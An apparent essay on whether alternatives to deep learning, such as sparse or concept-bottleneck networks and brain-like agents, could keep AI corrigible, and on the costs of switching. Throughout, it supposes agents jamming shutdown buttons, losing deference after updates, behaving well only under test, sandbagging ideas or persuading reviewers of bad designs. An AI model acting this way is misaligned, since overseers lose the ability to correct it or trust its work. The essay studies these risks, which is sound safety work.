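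The forum question *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* proposes HOUDINI as a basis for safer AI because people can understand how its functions fit together. One commenter replies that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but thinks it is a big mistake that so little alignment research goes into looking for one.

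### When a label misleads

A name like lib.nn_gs2_3 at least makes it obvious that nobody has checked what the function does, while a more descriptive name might give false confidence. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) makes this argument about a well-known type of causal diagram. In his example, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the calculations don't use them, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings wouldn't change the model's answers.

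Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that this is as hard for a node in a diagram as for a neuron. Writing "tree" beside a node doesn't show that the node responds to trees. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled network for one they understand.

Suppose a forklift follows the rule "if supervisor_objects, stop". A programmer wrote the rule, but the forklift learned from examples when to set supervisor_objects to true. In those examples, the supervisor always shouted her objections over the engine and nobody else spoke as loudly, so the forklift learned to set it to true for any voice above 70 decibels. Later, shouting from other workers keeps stopping the forklift, and further training raises the threshold to 85 decibels.

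| Event | Does the supervisor object? | supervisor_objects at first | supervisor_objects after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shouts "stop" at 80 decibels | Yes | On | Off |
| She says "stop" at 60 decibels | Yes | Off | Off |
| A colleague cheers at 90 decibels | No | On | On |

As with the warehouse robot, learning has made the forklift less deferential without changing the rule. Somebody who read only the rule and its label would approve the update. Reading the definition too would reveal the problem at once, because the definition is a single number. It would help very little if the definition were a network with a million weights.

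This supports an objection that several commenters made to Wentworth's title. A later review of the essay points out that a probabilistic program may need far fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network for the same task. The program is clearly easier to read if it needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, but people can't read either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer expects probabilistic programs to reach billions of unlabelled parts if anyone develops them into an AI with general abilities, and suggests a milder title saying that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

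Other commenters argued that structure helps even without labels. They said that discovering a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a large diagram would be great progress in understanding it, and that anyone who uses such a diagram directly knows this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the point. Some commenters also noted that engineers can connect a label to the world themselves, for instance by taking the season from a calendar and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. As with Holtman's stop button, this works only for things a sensor can detect.

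The problem of labels also affects designs that have a separate part for each safety goal. Nayebi suggests measuring deference in a language model by the probability it gives to a token that means "stop". An agent could give this token a high probability even if it had arranged for another program to continue its work. The part labelled "deference" would then score highly even though the agent was not deferring.

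### Networks with few connections

Developers can also train neural networks to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, so a person can follow them.

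Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The part that remained, which researchers call a circuit, was about one-sixteenth the size of the circuit in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and a later step copies that type to the end of the text.

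Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model's task was to close a list with the correct number of brackets, either one or two. Its circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and produce the wrong answer. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Someone who understood an agent's response to stop requests this well might be able to predict which requests it would fail to respond to.

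But according to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Studying each circuit by hand took them about a day, even though they had chosen circuits that seemed simple. They warn that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

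Most of a sparse network also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set individual weights to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules to describe when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the best rule on new text. About 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did about 10% from another sparse model. Sparsity clearly helps, since the rates for two ordinary networks were 1.5% and 0.4%. But even the rules that passed describe only when a weight matters and don't fully explain what it does.

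### Networks that use named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network turn its input into concepts that people have named, and base its output on those concepts. A bottleneck that lets nothing else through is easy to inspect, but it loses any information the named concepts don't cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add a second path for the missing information, and training meant to keep the named concepts out of that path. Because the second path also affects the output, people can't read everything that influences it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the network learn its own concepts in several layers instead of using a fixed list, but people still have to work out what those concepts mean.

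*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should decide how a language model represents concepts when they design it, as they do with memory and attention. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that they first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then put a layer of concepts between the main network and its output. The score for each possible next token y is an exact sum:

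score(y) = contributions of all the concepts + unexplained remainder.

Suppose an agent answers a request to stop with "stopping", which has a score of 4. Of this, 2.5 comes from the concept "following instructions", 0.5 from "machinery" and 1 from the remainder. After an update, the score is still 4, but "following instructions" contributes only 0.5 and the remainder contributes 3. The agent gives the same answer, so an ordinary test would miss the change. But the developers could see that most of the score no longer had a known source, and investigate before the behaviour changed.

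Steerling-8B lost far less efficiency than OpenAI's sparse models. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the company's experiments, the loss of efficiency did not grow with scale, and all its measures of interpretability improved. These are Guide Labs' own results, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also claims that controlling concepts directly can replace thousands of safety training examples. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes identifying the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model is running.

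A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the company trained the network on the same labels it uses to inspect it. This could make the network look readable even if the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. The objection is overstated for the last step, where the concepts' contributions add up to the score and removing one changes the score by a known amount. But the concept layer contains only 4% of the model's parameters, and the layers before it could reach a decision in an unreadable way, then activate whichever concepts produce that result.

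Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem, known as concept leakage. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. The model would still calculate the concept's effect correctly, but the label would be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole network.

### Finding deference and watching it change

To protect corrigibility, developers would have to find what makes an agent defer to its principal and recognise when an update has altered it. Researchers often look for such things by training a small classifier, or probe, on a network's activations. If the probe can detect when the principal has asked the agent to stop, the network must contain that information. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a network may contain information without using it. An agent could therefore represent the request perfectly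 and still ignore it.

Changing the activations is a better test of cause. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) includes experiments on a direction for "corrigibility", which the paper defines as willingness to be changed by a human user. Shifting a model's activations along this direction should make the model more willing to be changed. When asked whether it consents to a revision that would adjust its goals, the steered model agrees in every sample answer.

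In one of those answers, the model agrees because a revision makes something better. This is a poor reason for a corrigible agent to give, because it should accept correction even when it thinks the change is a mistake. The answers also show only that the model says yes, and Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that this is little evidence of how it will behave after further training.

Even if developers found a direction that really controlled deference, monitoring it alone would not be enough to predict whether the agent will stop. Suppose an agent stops whenever 2d − p is above 0, where d is the strength of its deference and p is its drive to finish the task. If d is 3 and p is 2, the result is 4 and the agent stops. If an update then teaches the agent persistence, raising p to 7 without changing d, the result is −1 and the agent continues. Developers who monitored only d would see no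 change. They would have to find everything that competes with deference, including anything the agent learned after they first looked.

Little or no published work seems to track a direction for corrigibility through an update. Zhang and colleagues came closer in their experiments on emergent misalignment, which compared activations before and after training, but they were not looking for deference. To study deference, researchers could find the direction in one version of a model, train the model on an unrelated skill, and test whether the same direction still controls its willingness to be shut down.

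Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could train a sparse network alongside a large model, with connections that translate between their activations, and use it to study only a narrow subject such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Deference could be added to that list. In early tests, changing one readable feature in the sparse network made an ordinary network more likely to end a piece of text with the wrong quotation mark. The ordinary network had only four layers, and developers would probably have to retrain the connections whenever it learned something new.

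## How hard it would be to replace deep learning

To replace deep learning with a safer paradigm, someone would have to find one that works and then persuade developers to use it. OpenAI's readable sparse networks already cost far more to train than equally capable ordinary networks, even though they are still neural networks. A paradigm less like deep learning could cost even more.

### The bitter lesson

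Many proposals for safer AI rely on people writing some of an agent's goals, rules or concepts by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI has failed repeatedly over 70 years of research. The methods that succeeded were general ones that improve with more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of moves, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode how people understand the game. Search, combined with learning from self-play, succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but argues that it tends to make a method more complicated and less able to benefit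 from extra computing power, so progress eventually levels off.

Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This is a problem for safety because the parts of an agent that people understand best are usually the ones they wrote themselves, and he would leave out almost all of these.

However, the lesson is not specific to neural networks. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and a program that searches for readable rules could use both. But a language with 50 operations has about 300 million programs of five steps and about 100 million billion of ten steps, so extra computing power soon helps very little unless something guides the search. Neural networks have been the most successful guides so far.

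Sutton's bitter lesson is also about performance. A fixed circuit that halts an agent when someone presses a button doesn't have to make the agent more intelligent, so Sutton's examples give no reason to expect it to fail. They are stronger evidence against a paradigm in which people write the agent's concepts.

### The hardware lottery

An idea can also lose because it doesn't suit the available computers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

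Researchers had most of the algorithms they needed for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The programming languages that AI researchers usually learned, LISP and Prolog, were better suited to symbolic methods. Neural networks began to succeed when researchers ran them on graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

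Hardware now favours deep learning. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were meant to be better at recognising rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that researchers use for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry may similarly neglect text diffusion because existing chips suit transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Capsule networks and text diffusion models are both neural networks, so a paradigm outside deep learning could fit the chips even less well.

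When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. Hardware is worth making only if people will use it for more than about three years, so companies design it for methods that are already commercially successful. A new paradigm might therefore get no special chips until it had shown good results, even if it needed those chips to produce them. This makes the weak performance of today's alternatives poor evidence of how good they could become, but it doesn't show that any of them would do well on better hardware.

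### Where past progress came from

Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

Researchers removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most removals less than doubled the amount. The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a text one piece at a time. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher level.

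Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the total depends on its logarithm:

share of the switch to transformers = ln(352) / ln(3,360) ≈ 72%.

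Together with the better balance, the share is 88%.

If one change of architecture, from LSTMs to transformers, produced most of the progress, another might produce as much again. This offers some encouragement to anyone looking for an alternative to deep learning. But LSTMs and transformers are both deep learning architectures trained by gradient descent, so the result doesn't show that leaving deep learning would bring a similar gain.

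It also suggests that a good alternative would be hard to recognise. Suppose the avoidable part of a standard network's error is C^(−0.10) and a rival's is 1.2 × C^(−0.12), where C is the computing power used, measured in multiples of a small laboratory's computing budget. At C = 1, the rival's avoidable error is 20% higher, and the laboratory would probably abandon it. The rival matches the standard network only at about 9,100 times that budget. At a million times the budget, the standard network would need 2.6 times as much computing power to match the rival. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms could behave like this, doing worse at small scale and better at large scale.

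Their estimates are uncertain because they trained models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than those they drew conclusions about, and their total is lower than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Any new paradigm would also start without years of work on how to scale it.

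### The gap on a shared benchmark

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is one of the few benchmarks on which symbolic programs and frontier models both compete. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

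*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) reports that purely symbolic methods dominated the benchmark's competition from 2020 to 2022, mostly by trying every short program in a cleverly chosen order. Entrants then began using neural networks to guide the search, and later to solve the puzzles directly. In 2024, the best score on the private test rose from 33% to 55.5%, and the vast majority of entrants used neural networks.

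In 2026, Favole and colleagues entered FairlySymbolic, a system with no neural networks, in the competition for the harder ARC-AGI-2. It keeps a population of 40 candidate programs, alters and recombines them, and favours those whose output is closest to the examples. A program might select the smallest object in a grid and change its colour, and anyone who knows the language it is written in can read it. The system solved 87 of 160 puzzles from a subset of ARC-AGI-1, but its results on ARC-AGI-2 are still limited.

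FairlySymbolic's language has 55 types of action. Favole and colleagues designed it by hand and extended it when they found gaps while working on practice puzzles. Sutton expects progress from this kind of work to level off. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) suggests two reasons why earlier symbolic systems did poorly on ARC. They may have been bad at perceiving what was in the grids, and some of the rules may be too complicated to express fully in code.

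A hybrid system by the programmer Jeremy Berman did much better, scoring 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. It used the language model Grok 4 to write and revise instructions in English. People can read the instructions, but a neural network wrote them and carried them out.

Compared with frontier models, systems without learning did best on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing in advance. The program maps every screen it has seen and every action it has tried, then takes the shortest route to an untried action. On a preview of six games, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. With 4,000 moves per game, an agent based on OpenAI's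 GPT-4.1 completed 5 levels of the three private games, one fewer than a program that moved at random.

That lead did not last. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of about $26,000. The graph program's 30 levels amount to 58%, but on a different set of games, so the similar scores do not mean the two systems are nearly equal. The program could take up to 96,000 moves per game, and it depends on the same action always having the same result. Its creators also found that it struggled when a game had too many possible screens to map.

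A single score can also make a deep learning model look weaker than it is. In July, OpenAI found that two settings tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it grew too long. If an alternative beats a frontier model on one test, the reason may be that the frontier model was poorly set up.

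ARC also understates the gap between FairlySymbolic and frontier models in ordinary work. FairlySymbolic cannot write software from an English description or answer a customer's letter, so no benchmark could compare the two on those tasks.

### Researchers who want another architecture

Some well-known critics of language models are developing alternatives, mainly to make AI more capable. Most of these alternatives still use neural networks.

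Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He proposes systems that learn to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, instead of every word or pixel. His design includes a fixed module that scores outcomes, much like the designs that keep an agent's goal separate from what it learns. But the design's world model is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the fixed module would depend on concepts that can change as the network learns.

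Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine program search with deep learning. Neural networks would suggest which programs to try, and people might be able to read the resulting program. This departs further from current practice than LeCun's approach does, but it still uses neural networks.

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a nearly corrigible agent will fix its own flaws, studies the safety of AI that would learn the way he thinks the brain does. Such a system might not resemble today's networks, but he expects it to learn a vast world model whose parts have no labels. Developers would still have much the same problem finding out what the agent wants. Byrnes studies this kind of AI because he thinks somebody may build it, and he does not claim that it would be safe by default.

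### What a safer system would cost

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. This gives a rough way to convert inefficiency into delay. If a safer system needs k times as much computing power to reach the same ability, and its developers' budget grows at that rate, they will reach it later by

ln(k) / ln(4.1) years.

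| Extra computing power needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 1.6 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 years |

OpenAI's sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones. They would therefore lag ordinary networks by three to five years, even if their developers had as much money as the leading companies and the networks stayed readable when scaled up.

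Developers of a new paradigm would probably have much less money. A commenter on *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* claims that 77% of all venture funding goes to existing approaches to AI, including 26% to OpenAI alone. Even if these figures are only roughly right, existing approaches receive far more than the £59 million budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The commenter adds that competition in AI has started to overcome decades-old barriers to building nuclear power stations, and any proposal to change direction has to overcome the same competitive pressure.

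### Who would adopt it

The commenter mainly asks who would choose the safer path. A company that switched alone would have a weaker product, while much of the benefit would go to everyone else. Its customers could move to a competitor, whose systems would still pose a risk.

Another commenter is more optimistic and expects a new architecture with strong safety guarantees to attract money and staff easily. The first commenter agrees that this is plausible but doubts it would be enough, because a start-up would still have to build advanced AI before much larger companies did, unless regulation or technical difficulties slowed those companies down.

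The first commenter suggests a less demanding strategy, which would not require a start-up to win a race. The start-up could develop its method just far enough to show that it works, is safer and would cause only modest delays, then persuade a leading developer to adopt it, perhaps by selling itself early. Investors may dislike this plan because an early sale limits their returns.

Convincing evidence would be hard to produce at that stage. A small prototype may look less capable than the method would be at scale, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give. It may also look safer, since an agent too weak to resist correction can appear corrigible. A cautious buyer would want the method tested on a large system, which only a leading developer could afford to train.

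A proof could help if it covered the learning procedure at any size and its assumptions held in practice. Evidence about a particular component, such as a stop mechanism that still works after any change to the network's weights, could also help. Developers could adopt that component without giving up deep learning, and they might lose little by doing so.

Leading developers have become more willing to discuss slowing down. In December 2026, the newsletter *AI #197* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", describing what he wants AI legislation to include and the steps his company had taken on its own. A company that accepts a slower pace might also accept a modest delay for a safer architecture. However, replacing deep learning could make much of its chips, software and staff expertise less useful, which slowing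 down would not do.

A safer system might also be useful without replacing deep learning systems. Carlsmith thinks there may be some commercial demand for agents that are easier to understand and steer. Even if they were too expensive for everyday work, people could use them occasionally for tasks where trust matters most, including research on making other AI safe.

### Abandoning the present path

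The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Harms works, would prefer that developers stop pursuing the current paradigm. It makes its case on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* calls the current approach a dead end for alignment and robustness, though perfectly good for capability. The objection is that gradient descent produces AI whose makers understand almost nothing about its internal workings.

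MIRI sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, if they had much deeper understanding and different formal tools. It doesn't specify those tools on the page, but it doesn't propose a return to the symbolic AI of the 1950s to the 1990s, which the page describes as misguided.

MIRI disputes the common argument that researchers need advanced AI to study how to make it safe, saying that existing models already offer decades of work. Researchers still can't fully explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, or why some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. They could study these cases without training anything more powerful.

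This answer is a good reason to do more research on existing models, but it is less convincing as a route to a new paradigm, because knowing why one network misbehaved may not reveal how to build something else. The plan also depends on almost all developers abandoning deep learning. If only the most cautious did, the rest would continue with less competition. But an agreement to stop would remove much of the commercial pressure that now keeps developers from trying slower methods.

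### Choosing among the available paths

Developers could instead favour the safer versions of methods they already have. The forum question *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?* argues that this makes sense when a safer path adds little expense and performs nearly as well. Researchers could work on that path and publish their results, while publishing less about the others. If the safer path became more advanced than the others, even developers with no interest in safety would switch to it.

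The candidates include copying a human brain in software, although according to the question this is very unlikely to arrive before other forms of advanced AI. Another is rewarding an AI for following an approved procedure instead of for the final result. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing a delivery, it can get more reward by jamming its shutdown button. Jamming the button would gain it nothing extra if it were rewarded for each approved step instead, provided its supervisors recognise what it is doing.

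Paul Christiano's candidate is the language-model agent, which combines a language model with ordinary software that lets it plan, use tools and keep notes. For a given level of capability, he would prefer a smaller model with better software around it. He expects this to make oversight easier and to lower the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Suppose two agents schedule deliveries equally well. One does all its planning inside a large network, while the other writes a plan that a small network carries out step by step. The developers can read the second agent's plan and delete any step that would make it ignore a stop request.

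This depends on capability staying the same. But a company that improves the software can also use it with a larger model, which makes the agent more capable without making it easier to oversee. Outside software also creates new places where learning can change the agent, such as the notes in which the purchasing agent recorded an exception to its approval rule.

Developers can start on this path now, without waiting for a new paradigm. But it keeps neural networks at the centre of the system, and each commercial success gives companies another reason to keep investing in them.

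### Asking AI to find the replacement

Carlsmith suggests a compromise in which developers continue with neural networks until AI is roughly as capable as people, then use large numbers of these AIs to look for a better paradigm before anyone builds a superintelligence. The AIs would do research that might otherwise take decades, and the new paradigm would not have to compete with deep learning today.

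AI systems already contribute to research that people can check. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of loops in it uses every line exactly twice. Mathematicians can check a proposed proof step by step, even if they don't know how the model found it.

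Language models have also helped produce symbolic programs. Favole and colleagues describe a system by Dyachenko in which a language model writes programs in a small, readable language. An evolutionary search then improves the programs without using the model again. Of 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model solved two by itself and the search solved four more. The result is modest, but it shows that a neural network can help start a search that produces programs with no neural network in them.

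A design for a new paradigm is much harder to check than the solution to a puzzle. Suppose an AI proposes 100 designs, of which only one would keep an agent corrigible. Human reviewers approve a good design 90% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. On average, they will approve 0.9 good designs and 4.95 bad ones, so an approved design has about a 15% chance of being good. If the AI makes bad designs convincing enough that reviewers approve 30% of them, the chance falls to about 3%.

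This could happen even if the AI weren't malicious. If its training rewarded it for winning approval, it might have learned what reviewers find persuasive. Reviewers might also miss an honest mistake by the AI, as other researchers missed the flaw in Harms's formula for a corrigible agent.

Reviewers could use a slightly weaker AI that they already trust, give it more time or run many copies of it, and rely on checking being easier than inventing. Carlsmith doubts that this works across a large gap in ability, and asks whether a huge team of ordinary online workers could judge research in string theory. When people can't evaluate a result, they have to evaluate the process that produced it. If that process is a neural network, evaluating it requires the transparency that the new paradigm was supposed to provide.

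An AI that didn't want a more corrigible successor could also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers might never notice, because they can't inspect ideas it doesn't share. The plan is therefore safest if the present AI is already corrigible enough to help honestly, and if it supplies proofs that a simple program can check. Those proofs would still require a precise statement of corrigibility, which nobody has written yet.

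The plan would also require developers to stop at roughly human-level AI while the research took place, even though the same AI could help them build a more powerful neural network. Carlsmith himself says hoping for a new paradigm offers little guidance on how to make AI safer in the near term.

### If a new paradigm makes matters worse

A better way of building AI might make it more capable before anyone had made it safe. If a new method were 100 times more efficient and ran on existing chips, developers could almost immediately gain the equivalent of 3.3 years of growth in computing power. They would have less time to test each new level of ability, and smaller groups could afford to train systems that only the largest companies can train today.

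Supporters might also be wrong about which approach is safer. Pushing one approach ahead of the others is hard to reverse, because companies would keep using the more capable method even if researchers later found a flaw in it. Developers who adopt the method might also remove its safety features. For example, if the goal is in a separate program, another developer can copy the rest of the design and replace the goal with one that gives no weight to correction.

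The commenter who wants more alignment research on neurosymbolic AI also thinks the start-ups now pursuing other architectures are only adding to the risk.

These views are compatible if researchers choose their experiments carefully. They could teach a small symbolic learner and a neural network of similar ability to obey a stop signal, train both on the same unrelated task and compare how often each still obeys. The result would be direct evidence on whether the symbolic learner is better at staying corrigible as it learns, and would do little to help anyone build a more powerful AI.

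## Which safety properties would survive a change of architecture

Nearly all current safety work deals with neural networks, and much of it with language models in particular. A new architecture could therefore have stronger guarantees in one respect and still be less safe overall until researchers had replaced the safety methods that no longer applied.

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued for working on existing methods. He thought developers might match human abilities with "prosaic" AI, which needs no new ideas about how intelligence works. They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, and nobody had a ready method for making such a system pursue human values. For example, an automated company that maximises its profit could learn to influence governments and extort people as well as to make cheaper goods. If researchers already have the methods that will produce such AI, they can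 study its faults now.

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Gauthier warned that safety work may not outlast the methods it studies. A safety problem can disappear along with its technology, and if the problem remains, the old solution may not work. In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand working horses, and their waste threatened public health. A planner of the time would have looked for better ways to remove the waste, but the car eliminated the problem. Horses also ran people over, as cars still do, but airbags and stop lights have little in common with whatever protected people from runaway horses. Gauthier's list of assumptions that might not last included gradient-based learning, fixed tasks and training a system before deploying it.

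Some of Gauthier's reviewers replied that safety research might transfer to a new paradigm. He agreed about its most philosophical parts but was not convinced about the technical work. Some kinds of work would probably transfer better than others, because each depends on different features of the system.

| Kind of safety work | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Targets, such as specifications and constitutions | A way to convey the target to the system |
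| Behavioural tests | An agent that stays much as it was when tested |
| Training methods | The learning procedure and what the system already knows |
| Tools for reading internals | Parts whose roles people can identify |
| Readable reasoning | Long reasoning that has to pass through words |

### Byrnes's brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes has described one alternative in enough detail to check against this list. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he imagines an agent that uses a yet-to-be-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning. Most of the agent learns a world model from scratch, as he thinks the brain's cortex does. Programmers write a smaller part that computes the reward. In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem do this, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. The agent develops desires from its experience of reward, plans how to satisfy them and keeps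 learning for as long as it runs.

Programmers can put any reward function they like in the source code. This resembles designs that keep an agent's goal in a separate program, but it protects less because the reward function stays fixed while the agent learns the desires that determine what it does. Byrnes thinks the wrong reward function would produce an agent with no concern for people, and that nobody yet knows the right one.

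### Targets

A description of what an agent should want doesn't depend on how the agent learns. In *CAST*, Max Harms calls corrigibility as a singular target "a target, rather than a technique", suited to both present training methods and better architectures. He thinks even people who expect present methods to fail should aim for it once somebody finds a method that works. One commenter thinks Harms's later doubts about repeated testing and repair count against current ways of training and checking AI, but not against the target, and might mean that a radical change of architecture is necessary.

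Potham and Harms explain corrigibility partly through short stories. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent pursued something other than its principal's control. In another, the agent finds a refrigerator door open, closes it because spoilage can't be reversed, and tells the principal in case there was a reason to leave it open. They count this as correct. Engineers could use the same stories to judge a neural network, a symbolic program or Byrnes's agent.

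Methods for teaching an agent what corrigibility means are harder to carry over to another architecture. Developers can give a language model a constitution and train it on examples of following one. Potham and Harms also propose comparing places to store the model's understanding of its principal, including its prompt, its weights and an external memory. Byrnes's agent might eventually read a constitution and understand it perfectly, but it would follow the document only if its reward function had given it a desire to. Programmers would have to turn a description of corrigibility into code that computes a reward, and Harms's failed formula for corrigibility shows how badly this can go.

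Byrnes leaves the choice of target open. His candidates include an agent that always tries to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do at that moment, which is close to corrigibility, and an agent that wants only to complete a narrow task, such as designing a better solar cell. He expects any agent with strong preferences about the distant future to have reasons to resist correction, and an agent with no such preferences to achieve little. People have preferences about the distant future alongside other kinds, and he thinks a brain-like agent could too, but researchers still have to work out how.

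### Behavioural tests

A shutdown test needs a task, a stop signal and a record of what the agent did, so testers could adapt it to almost any architecture. The results would be harder to interpret, because testers' experience of which tests predict real behaviour comes from language models. Potham and Harms proposed testing whether corrigible behaviour carries over between architectures, in models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but they reported no results and their proposal concerned current large models.

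According to Byrnes, reinforcement learning works today because researchers can correct their mistakes. If a trained agent does the wrong thing, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. This stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat the researchers' intervention as an obstacle to plan around. The agent might then behave well in tests as part of its plan. Before agents can do this, developers would see better demonstrations and higher profits, and might conclude from these that they had solved the problem.

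That argument applies to any agent that plans well enough, whatever its architecture. Byrnes's agent poses a further difficulty because there is never a finished version to test. Its programmers can design what he calls a "childhood environment", but the agent then keeps learning in the real world, which they don't control. He compares them to parents whose grown-up child moves to a distant city and finds that other habits work better there. He would start by assuming that, after a long time in the real world, the agent's behaviour depends on that world and the agent's innate disposition, including its reward function, and hardly at all on its childhood.

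If he is right, a test at the end of childhood is weak evidence about the agent's later behaviour. Statistical checks on each update would also be hard to apply, since an agent that learns continuously has no separate updates to accept or reject.

### Training methods and what text provides

Language models learn a great deal about people before anyone trains them to be helpful. When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it usually repairs the code, even though deleting all the code would also remove the leaks. Byrnes recalls that everyone in AI once expected reinforcement learners to exploit this kind of loophole. He argues that no principle separates a loophole from an ingenious solution, because both satisfy the specification in a way its author didn't foresee.

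He attributes the difference to imitation. A language model that has learned to predict what people write can also behave roughly as they would, and he thinks its abilities come overwhelmingly from this imitation. He thinks it also keeps language models from working out things far beyond what people already know. His agent would not have that limit, but it would also lack the good behaviour that comes from imitating people. For comparison, if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to 0, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice.

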